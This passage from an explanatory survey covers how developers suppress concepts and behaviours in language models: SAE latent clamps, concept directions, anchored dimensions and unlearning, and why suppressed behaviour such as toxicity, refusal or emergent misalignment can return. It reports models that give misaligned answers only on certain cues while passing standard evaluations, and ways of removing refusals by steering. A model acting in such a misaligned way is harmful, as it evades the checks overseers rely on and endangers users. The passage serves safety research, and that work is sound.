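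Known concept alignment starts from the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most strongly. Another language model rates how well these tokens fit the concept's label. This could expose a "sports" direction that mainly promotes female names. But the score doesn't use any input text, so it can't detect extra information in how strongly the concept responds to different passages.

Madsen and colleagues also trained models with widely varying amounts of compute and found that all four metrics improved with scale. This is good evidence that larger models predict the labels better and depend less on the residual, but not that leakage falls with scale, since leakage could increase while all four metrics improved.

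### Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues suppress a concept in two ways at once. First, they add a negative multiple of the concept's direction to the hidden state, at every position the model has yet to fill and in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Second, they lower the logits of tokens that the concept's direction promotes:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, a),

where a is the token's alignment with the concept and s sets the strength. The maximum matters because some tokens have negative alignment. With s = 3, a token with an alignment of 2 loses 6 points, and a token with an alignment of −1 keeps its logit. Without the maximum, the second token would gain 3 points. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept about publishing by plain subtraction, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

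The mask on tokens has an advantage over setting the concept's own value to zero because it lowers the logit of a slur even if the unknown part or the residual raised it. But it lowers the logit by a fixed amount, so a large enough contribution from elsewhere can still produce the slur. The mask also acts on vocabulary, not meaning. A threat such as "you'll regret coming here" may contain no token that aligns with toxicity and so get past the mask, and a moderator's chatbot might become unable to quote the abuse it is reporting.

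The rule is largely untested in practice. Madsen and colleagues illustrate the mask's effect with the publishing concept, but their steering benchmark covers only amplification. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, they generated 128 tokens from a fixed prompt. Another language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The two scores are combined using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

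| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. In the pretrained model, steering had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having been trained with an added concept direction.

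They therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training, in which they added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept. One loss rewarded the model for raising that concept's value towards 1, and another rewarded it for choosing words typical of the concept. They never subtracted a direction during this training. By their explanation, subtraction would still be unfamiliar to the model, so there is little reason to assume that suppression improved as much as amplification.

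The same benchmark could not test suppression by reversing the sign of the steering, because the unsteered texts scored only 0.033 for the chosen concept and there was almost nothing to suppress. A proper test would start with prompts that reliably bring out the concept, suppress it, and then measure how often it still appears and how the quality of the text changes.

Sun and colleagues came closer to such a test with their toxicity chatbot, in which users can set one neuron for benign replies and another for toxic ones. The chatbot recognised harmful messages with 99.96% accuracy, and its steering score was 91%. They do not break down the remaining 9%, so it is unclear how often the chatbot gave a toxic reply when set for a benign one. Their test also sets a neuron for the desired behaviour, which is easier than only switching off the undesired one.

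### Reserving a dimension for deletion

Both language models learn where to represent each concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead chose a concept's location in advance so that they could later delete the concept. They tested this on a very small network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuilds it, with "red" as the concept to delete.

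The network scales each compressed vector to length 1. For a few examples labeled "red", training adds a penalty of 1 − z₁, where z₁ is the vector's first component. The penalty is zero only when z₁ is 1, and because the length is fixed, every other component must then be 0. The other dimensions therefore cannot hold a second copy of pure red. Another term keeps the colours from crowding together. About 83 labeled examples, out of 96,064 training samples, were enough to place red on the first dimension.

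Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component while the network runs, which turns (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) into (0, 0.6, 0, 0). Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first dimension. The network then rescales the remaining components, so the same colour becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

The table shows how much each method increased the mean squared error of the reconstructed colour, from a starting error of zero. In the "reserved" network, extra penalties pushed all colours away from the first dimension early in training, and a stronger pull then moved red back into it.

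| Colour | Anchored: suppression | Anchored: weight ablation | Reserved: suppression | Reserved: weight ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, rebuilding red as a medium grey would give an error of 0.25, and rebuilding it as a random colour would give 0.33 on average, so the output had lost red almost completely.

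The anchored network represented cyan, the opposite of red, on the negative side of the red dimension. Suppression acted only on the positive side, much like the maximum in Steerling-8B's mask, so it did not affect cyan. Deleting the whole dimension destroyed both colours. In leakage terms, the red dimension was overfull, and the additional penalties removed everything but red from it.

The method also worked for a concept that needs more than one dimension. Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to two dimensions and deleted both. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, while black, grey and white were unaffected.

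These results are promising but have limits, even within the toy setting. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment and reported the one with the most selective damage. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error. For weight ablation in the reserved network, this measure averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.98 for the network they reported. They also had to adjust the strength of each penalty during training because they found no fixed settings that worked.

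The penalties may not be the only reason that cyan survived, because the reserved network had five dimensions and the anchored one had only four. Colours vary in three ways, and so does a four-dimensional vector of fixed length, so the anchored network had no spare dimension. The reserved network could lose one and still represent every colour.

Weight ablation leaves the network's earlier layers intact. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that these layers may still respond to red inputs in a recognisable way, which could help someone recover the deleted concept. They did not retrain the network to find out how quickly it would relearn red.

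It is also uncertain whether the method would work in a language model. In the colour network, all information passes through the four or five numbers, but most language models have connections that carry information around each layer, so a concept could bypass its reserved dimension. Anchoring would also have to be weaker. The activations for pure red can point entirely along the reserved dimension because the network has nothing else to represent about it. A toxic sentence also has a topic, a grammar and a language, so its activations can't point entirely along a toxicity dimension. The model needs other dimensions to represent those properties, and those dimensions could also hold information about toxicity.

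## What suppressing one latent leaves in place

Most language models have no reserved dimensions and no units trained on labels, so a developer who wants to stop a behaviour has to find a latent for it after training. Clamping that latent changes only its own contribution to the activation. Other latents and the reconstruction error can still contribute to the behaviour, and later layers may partly compensate for the change.

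### The algebra of a clamp

To clamp a latent, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, replace its strength f with a fixed value c before decoding, and then add back the reconstruction error, e. If the chosen latent is number 1, with direction d₁, the next layer receives, in place of the activation x,

x′ = b + c d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + e = x + (c − f₁)d₁.

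Setting latent 1 to c leaves the other latents and the error unchanged. Adding the error back is optional, but leaving it out would change the activation on every token, including those where latent 1 already had the value c.

Suppose a later layer computes a readout, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and the model gives a toxic reply only when the readout exceeds 2.5. Because the readout is a sum, each part of the activation contributes to it separately.

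| Contribution from | No clamp | Labeled latent at zero | Labeled latent at zero, new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled latent | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Toxic reply? | Yes | No | Yes |

The clamp works in the first context because the remaining 2.0 is below the threshold. In a context that doubles the second latent's contribution, the total is 3.5 and the toxic reply returns, although the labeled latent is still at zero. A developer who tested only the first context would conclude that the clamp had removed the behaviour.

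Ablating one latent at a time would not reveal the problem in advance. Without the clamp, zeroing only the second latent leaves a readout of 3.5, so the toxic reply still appears. The second latent then seems irrelevant, even though it and the error together supply 40% of the readout.

A stronger clamp can cover more contexts. In the new context, the labeled latent would have to contribute −1.0 or less to keep the total from exceeding 2.5, so it would have to be clamped to a negative value. Similarly, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that setting biology latents to zero was ineffective at making a model lose biology knowledge, and they had to use negative values. However, a negative value only offsets the other contributions, so a context that increased them further would bring the behaviour back. Cui, Shen and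 Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that they could restore most suppressed behaviour while the clamped latents stayed near their set values.

### Concepts spread over several latents

One reason for a second contribution is that an SAE may split a concept between latents. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding the second latent greatly improves the classifier, the concept is probably split. Both latents are easy to recognise, so the split does little harm to interpretation, but a developer who wants to suppress the concept has to clamp both.

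Absorption is harder to notice because the main latent appears to cover the whole concept. In the earlier example, a latent for the word "short" was active instead of the "starts with S" latent. Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used the first-letter information in the "short" latent. That latent's direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the first-letter direction as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they removed the first-letter part of its direction before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

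The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Without absorption, the word "short" would need two active latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. If the "short" latent includes the first-letter direction, one active latent gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. When they made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

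They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists absorption among the properties researchers typically measure when evaluating an SAE.

Sparsity also affects which mistakes a developer should expect. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many cases. With many active latents per token, they missed fewer cases but also responded to unrelated tokens. Clamping a latent that misses cases leaves some of the behaviour in place, while clamping one that responds too widely causes side effects.

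Refusal, a safety-related behaviour, has the same kind of structure. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline, for reasons such as harmful content, missing information or a request beyond its abilities. Different kinds of refusal shared a core of SAE latents, but each kind also had its own.

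Joad and colleagues also removed a whole direction from the activations at every layer, which is more thorough than ablating one latent. Removing a direction computed from safety refusals almost eliminated those refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities, or that treated the model as a person. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. Much of the refusal that remained after the first attempt was therefore due to the narrow choice of examples. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting more varied examples, but only for variants they have thought of.

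### What the SAE fails to rebuild

No edit to the latents can change information in the reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models choose an output language, therefore treats an SAE's accuracy as a limit on what an analysis of its latents can establish. It measures accuracy as

1 − (length of the error / length of the activation).

This measure is stricter than the share of variance explained, because variance depends on squared length. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance still leaves an error about 32% as long as the activation's distance from the average activation. At 65%, the lowest figure for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs described earlier, the error is about 59% of that distance.

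A large error matters more for suppression if it contains more than noise. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they could predict much of the error from the activation with a linear formula. They suggest that the error consists largely of ordinary directions that the SAE has not yet learned. This would also explain why they could predict less of the error in larger SAEs, which have learned more of those directions. A concept without a latent could therefore still have a direction in the activations.

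Missing concepts are common in at least one large SAE. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP, a network that represents images, and matched each latent to a concept automatically. The latents covered 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts, but only 55% of a list of 7,827 more varied ones. Automated matching can overlook a concept that several latents represent together, so these figures may understate coverage.

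The error may also be largest on the kinds of input developers have tested least. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike the training data activate more latents and often produce a larger reconstruction error. If an unusual phrasing raised the error's contribution in the threshold example from 0.5 to 1.1, the total with the clamp would be 2.6, and the toxic reply would return even though no latent had changed. A larger error doesn't always contain more information about the behaviour, so the clamp won't necessarily fail on unusual inputs, but the possibility is a reason to test them.

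### Later layers that compensate

Studies of ablation show that later layers often restore part of the lost output, an effect researchers call self-repair. The example so far has left this out by assuming that the rest of the model does not react to the clamp.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with seven billion weights on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

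After the ablation, a later attention layer contributed more than before, a response called the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of what was lost.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect on ordinary text after ablating single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They measured self-repair as the expected drop in a logit minus the actual drop. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit was higher after the ablation than before.

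Possibly 30% of the repair came from a rescaling step. Before computing the logits, the model divides the activation by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger. Suppose a logit of 10 includes 0.5 from the ablated head, and rescaling makes the rest 2% larger. The logit falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69 instead of 9.5, even though no other component changed its output.

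A head that contributes more after other heads are removed may not be "repairing" the model, in the sense of detecting damage and starting to compensate for it. Its contribution may always vary with the signal it receives, and comparing the model before and after the removal can't distinguish these two explanations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) makes such a comparison in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, for a head that helps to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head added 0.07 to the advantage of the right name in the intact model, and 0.21 after the researchers removed the heads that normally do this task.

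Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by changing a signal gradually. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these neurons to values between normal (λ = 1), neutral (λ = 0) and the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. For most of them, the contribution was close to a straight line:

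contribution = baseline + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, with a baseline of 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 normally, +1 when the signal is neutral and +4 when the signal is reversed. It opposes the signal even in the intact model, and ablating the signal removes that opposition. The researchers tested 81 components, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

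If this account is right, the counterweights oppose a stronger clamp more. Setting a latent to a negative value can push a signal past neutral, and the counterweights would then support the original behaviour more than they do after ablation to zero. But the evidence is narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues read a one-word verdict from components they had chosen for their association with words such as "true" and "false". They leave open whether the result applies to longer text.

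Compensation may matter less in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like the one about Mary and John to compare six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. In each model, they ablated heads that support the right name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5. The smallest model made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. One reason is that the smallest model has a group of heads that normally lower the right name's advantage by 1.1, and ablation weakens their effect. Similar heads in the largest model lower it by only 0.2, so weakening them makes up for less of the loss. A second family of models showed the same trend with size.

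The trend may not apply to every task or kind of intervention, since the model in which McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation was also fairly large. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found a form of resistance that was more common in their largest model. They used SAE latents to push models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, interrupted its own answer with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. McKenzie and colleagues amplified irrelevant latents and did not suppress a behaviour, but their result shows that a model can counteract a change to its latents over several sentences.

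In the threshold example, the clamp removes 3.0 from the readout. If later layers restored 20% of that, the total would be 2.6 and the model would still give the toxic reply, even in the original context. A developer would notice this failure immediately. A greater risk is that self-repair, which varies a lot between prompts, is weak on the test prompts and strong on others.

### Suppressing French in Gemma 3

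Even when a clamp reliably stops a behaviour, the model may keep related abilities. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this by suppressing latents in Google's Gemma 3 that each respond to a single language, then measuring how well the model could produce, understand and translate that language. Ablating one French latent suppressed the model's production of French but didn't impair its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The paper concludes that such interventions affect a model's output without changing its knowledge.

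The clamp stopped a behaviour, writing French, without removing the capability to understand French. To understand French, the model must still represent a great deal about its vocabulary and grammar. The result is less direct evidence about the capability to write French. Removing the clamp would restore that capability, but the model's good comprehension does not prove that some prompt could make it write French with the clamp on. Testing that would require a wide range of prompts that call for French.

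Language is a convenient test case because it is easy to check which language a reply is in and to measure production and comprehension separately. Many safety behaviours have a similar division. The French result would be close to ideal for toxicity, because a moderator's chatbot still has to recognise abuse, but it would be a failure for dangerous knowledge, where the aim is to remove what the model knows.

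In other ways, a language is an easier target than most safety behaviours. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) changed one latent in two earlier Gemma models and switched their output from English to another language with up to 90% success. Few behaviours are likely to depend so heavily on one latent. Refusal involves many, according to Joad and colleagues.

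The French study also has a lower standard of success than suppressing toxicity would. Suppression counts as successful in the study even if the model can express the same content in English, whereas a model that can't use a particular insult but expresses the same contempt in politer words is still toxic. The study is therefore good evidence that stopping an output can leave the underlying knowledge intact, but weak evidence that suppressing one latent would be enough to stop a safety-relevant behaviour.

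### Side effects on unrelated tasks

Clamping a latent can also change more than intended. O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal latent, instead of suppressing one, to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. To find the latent, they recorded which latents were active while the model refused one dangerous request. They then clamped the candidates one at a time and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. The table shows its effect on the model's responses to requests from a safety benchmark, to MMLU and to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

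| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Unsurprisingly, the model also refused more safe requests. The fall in exam scores is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's exam answers. The model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. They found similar losses with a refusal latent in Llama 3.1 8B. Losing the reconstruction error can't be the cause in Phi-3 Mini, because they added the error back.

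One would expect these losses if the refusal latent were overfull and also carried information the model uses for maths or factual recall. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal latents may be entangled with general capabilities.

In the paper's control experiment, amplifying a latent for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, could lower the scores even more than amplifying the refusal latent. Both latents might encode more than their labels describe, but a simpler, more general explanation is that any large, constant addition disrupts the later layers. A comparison with random directions of the same size would help to separate the two possibilities.

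Clamp strength also matters more than leakage alone would predict. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal latents at 4, the success rate of one type of automated attack fell from 54% to 13%. MMLU fell by only three points, and GSM8K rose slightly, to 84.5%. If the latents had held information the model needs for maths, fixing them at 4 should have removed it too. Damage that appears mainly at high values suggests that the clamp pushed activations outside the range the later layers can handle.

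Other studies reduced side effects by changing how strongly or when they intervened. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found that steering at constant strength often caused repeated words or wrong answers, and that reducing the strength as the text went on made the output more stable. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the side effects of earlier methods to imprecise interventions. It clamps latents only when a classifier flags the input as concerning the unwanted topic, which improved results considerably. This improvement doesn't show that the latents encode only the unwanted topic, because a clamp that stays off during a maths question can't affect the answer, whatever the latent encodes.

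The refusal experiment provides limited evidence about suppression because clamping a latent at c changes the activation by (c − f₁)d₁. If a refusal latent is inactive on a maths question, f₁ is 0, so clamping it at 12 adds a large vector while clamping it at zero changes nothing. Ablating a latent on tokens where it is active and measuring the harm would be a better test of whether it represents more than its label describes. Clamping to a negative value on every token carries a risk closer to the one O'Brien and colleagues observed, because it also changes activations where the latent was inactive.

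### Latents that are easy to interpret but steer poorly

Some latents have clear labels but little influence on the output. Kulkarni and colleagues gave each of their 65,536 image latents two scores. The interpretability score measures how well the latent's activity matches a named concept. For the steerability score, they showed a blank white image to a model that describes images, set the latent to a fixed value, and compared the model's one-word description with the latent's label. They then grouped the latents by whether they were above or below average on each score.

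| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 23,763 (36.26%) | 16,403 (25.03%) |
| High interpretability | 13,022 (19.87%) | 12,348 (18.84%) |

About 20% of all latents were easy to interpret but steered poorly. Among the interpretable latents, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability, so a clear label was only slightly useful for predicting whether a latent could control the output. The exact counts depend on using the averages as cut-offs, and the latents came from an image network, so the proportions may differ in a language model.

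Steerability in this sense measures whether a latent can produce a concept by itself, not whether removing it would stop the concept. Suppose a labeled latent contributes 2.0 to the readout and everything else contributes 0.8. The latent would steer poorly because it can't reach the threshold of 2.5 alone, but ablating it would stop the behaviour in that context by reducing the total from 2.8 to 0.8. In the first example, by contrast, the labeled latent contributes 3.0, which is enough to produce the behaviour alone, but the behaviour can also occur without it.

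## Whether a suppressed behaviour returns with further training

Clamping a latent leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers can instead intervene on the labeled latents during training, so that the new weights don't produce the behaviour even without a clamp. Researchers have tested this most closely on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

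### Persona latents

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues, who found the "toxic persona" latent, produced the effect by training models on about 6,000 questions with incorrect answers from a single field, such as car maintenance or personal finance. They tested the models on 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it promoted illegal or unethical acts or expressed an intent to harm or control people. Models trained on correct answers from the same fields did not become misaligned.

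Steering with the toxic persona latent could induce misalignment in the original GPT-4o and suppress it in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single latent caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or brought a misaligned model's rate of such answers back to nearly its original level.

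Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on ordinary pretraining text, so the toxic persona direction probably existed before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad advice. If so, the narrow training strengthens a persona the model could already produce. That would explain why only 200 benign examples were enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

A repair this quick may not remove much. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including later fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers. In each case, models could pass the standard evaluation and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained certain cues. The behaviour in such a model is "removed" only in the weakest of the four senses, and only on the test prompts.

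### Blocking the latents during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping a few latents from growing stronger during fine-tuning. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, with an SAE on the output of layer 20. They chose the latents in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice and recorded which latents had become much more or much less active than in the original.
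2. They steered with each candidate. A useful latent had to induce misalignment in the original model and, with the sign reversed, repair it in the misaligned copy.
3. They ranked the remaining latents by the largest effect each could produce while keeping incoherent answers within a limit, such as 10%, and kept 20.

They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with an extra penalty:

L_block = average over tokens of [ Σ_{k in K⁺} max(0, z_k − z_k,base)² + Σ_{k in K⁻} max(0, z_k,base − z_k)² ].

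Here z_k is the latent's strength in the model during training, and z_k,base is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. K⁺ contains the latents that rise with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fall. If a latent in K⁺ has a strength of 0.5 in the original, raising it to 0.8 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the penalty, while lowering it to 0.2 adds nothing. Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times this penalty.

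After training on financial advice without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of evaluation prompts, compared with none for the original model. With λ = 1,000, 21% of answers were misaligned and hardly any were incoherent. With λ = 100,000, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent.

Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the model on six other tasks: bad health, legal, career, educational and car advice, and insecure code. With λ = 13,000, misalignment was 93% lower on average than without the penalty. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Performing well meant giving the bad advice that the training data called for, so the models still learned the narrow behaviour but mostly did not become misaligned more broadly.

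Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, chosen without the steering test, reduced misalignment only partly. The effect also depended on penalising enough latents at once. Misalignment dropped sharply when the set grew from 10 to 13, but penalising only the three added latents had little effect.

### The return of misalignment under longer training

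Those results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually returned, even with large values of λ. After two passes with λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned.

The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked latents had hardly moved in the forbidden direction on the training text. A developer who monitored only those values would have had no warning of the misaligned answers. But those answers came from prompts unrelated to the bad advice in the training data, and the penalty measured on that data doesn't show whether the latents moved as little on the other prompts.

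Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return. One is that fine-tuning rearranged the model's activations and so changed what the latents meant. A penalty on the same 20 latents might then no longer act on the same information. To check this, they measured how accurately the SAE rebuilt layer 20's activations during the longer training, and found that its accuracy remained stable. This is weak evidence that the latents kept their meaning, because an SAE can rebuild an activation accurately even if one of its latents now responds to something else. Steering the changed model with the original latents would be a more direct test.

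Another possibility is that training changed the later layers in a way that bypassed the block. The penalty on layer 20 can adjust only the weights up to that layer, so layers 21 to 32 could still reconstruct the behaviour. In the shorter training, freezing these layers reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence. Over longer training, misalignment returned even with these layers frozen, so changes in them were not necessary for it to return.

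The changes to the later layers weren't sufficient to produce the behaviour either, at least in the model with 32% misalignment. At every token this model generated, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced its layer-20 activation with the one the original model computed for the same text. The later layers kept their new weights, but misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. Whatever produced the misaligned answers therefore had to be present in the activations by layer 20.

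This fits the remaining explanation, that the 20 latents covered only some of the directions in layer 20 that can cause misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the changed model, they found another 20 latents that could steer it. They scored each latent by adding the misalignment it could induce to the misalignment it could repair. The new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set.

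They then repeated the long training with a set of 100 latents drawn from both searches. This partly restored the effect, with misalignment consistently lower than with the original 20. But the larger set also included extra latents from the first search, so some of the improvement may come from blocking more relevant latents rather than from finding the new route. In their other experiments, blocking very large sets tended to lower performance on the training task. Even a penalty on every latent would leave the reconstruction error unpenalized.

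### Telling recovery from fresh learning

The longer training in BLOCK-EM used more of the bad advice that causes emergent misalignment. The result shows that the block didn't last, but not whether the model recovered a behaviour it had kept or learned it again. Researchers use relearning tests to try to distinguish these possibilities. They have developed the tests mainly for unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest.

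Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an early test of this kind. They took a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts, called T, and tested it on the remaining fifth, V. Since T contains no information about V, a correct answer on V must come from something left in the weights, or from luck. They calculated

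recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, as long as unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. In those cases, unlearning had hidden most of the facts rather than removed them.

A recovery rate has to be compared with chance. Random guessing on four-choice questions gives an accuracy of about 25%. If the original model scores 75%, guessing gives a recovery rate of 33% even when nothing has been recovered. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 66%, which is 82% of the way from chance to the original score.

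Deeb and Roger checked their test using invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after retraining on T. This control measures how much a model can gain from retraining alone, including from learning the question format. They also built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts, by teaching the birthdays to its first half and applying unlearning only to its second half. Its accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, which shows that the test can detect hidden facts.

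For birthdays learned in fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods gave recovery rates below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is shallower and easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. An evaluation that teaches a model facts and then removes them may therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

A method could also hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining on T would not reveal V. The test needs independent facts, and a behaviour such as toxicity doesn't divide into independent parts. A model that trains on half of a collection of toxic comments will get better at producing the other half, whether or not it had kept any of the behaviour after suppression.

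### A control model that never had the capability

For skills and behaviours, it is better to compare how fast the suppressed model relearns the capability with how fast a model that never had it learns it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, as the control, on English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

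When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the bilingual and English-only models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. The difference had not been visible in its outputs, so the advantage must have come from what remained in its weights. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared for multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and compared each model's fastest relearning, because a poorly chosen rate can make any model look resistant.

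This is strong evidence against judging removal by a model's outputs, even on a very large set of prompts. If a clamp made a chatbot behave exactly like one that had never read a toxic comment, the two could still respond very differently to further training.

Work from 2026 has refined these comparisons and found that relearning remains a problem:

- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes models on harmless data that excludes the target material. An unlearned model tends to recover the target anyway, whereas a model retrained without it ideally should not.
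- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at the same accuracy before relearning. Otherwise, a method that removed little to begin with can appear robust simply because it has little left to regain.
- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that resists relearning better than several older ones, but still less well than retraining without the unwanted data.
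- *BLADE* (2026) tested its own method and a strong competitor by fine-tuning on the removed material for one pass. Performance got worse for both.

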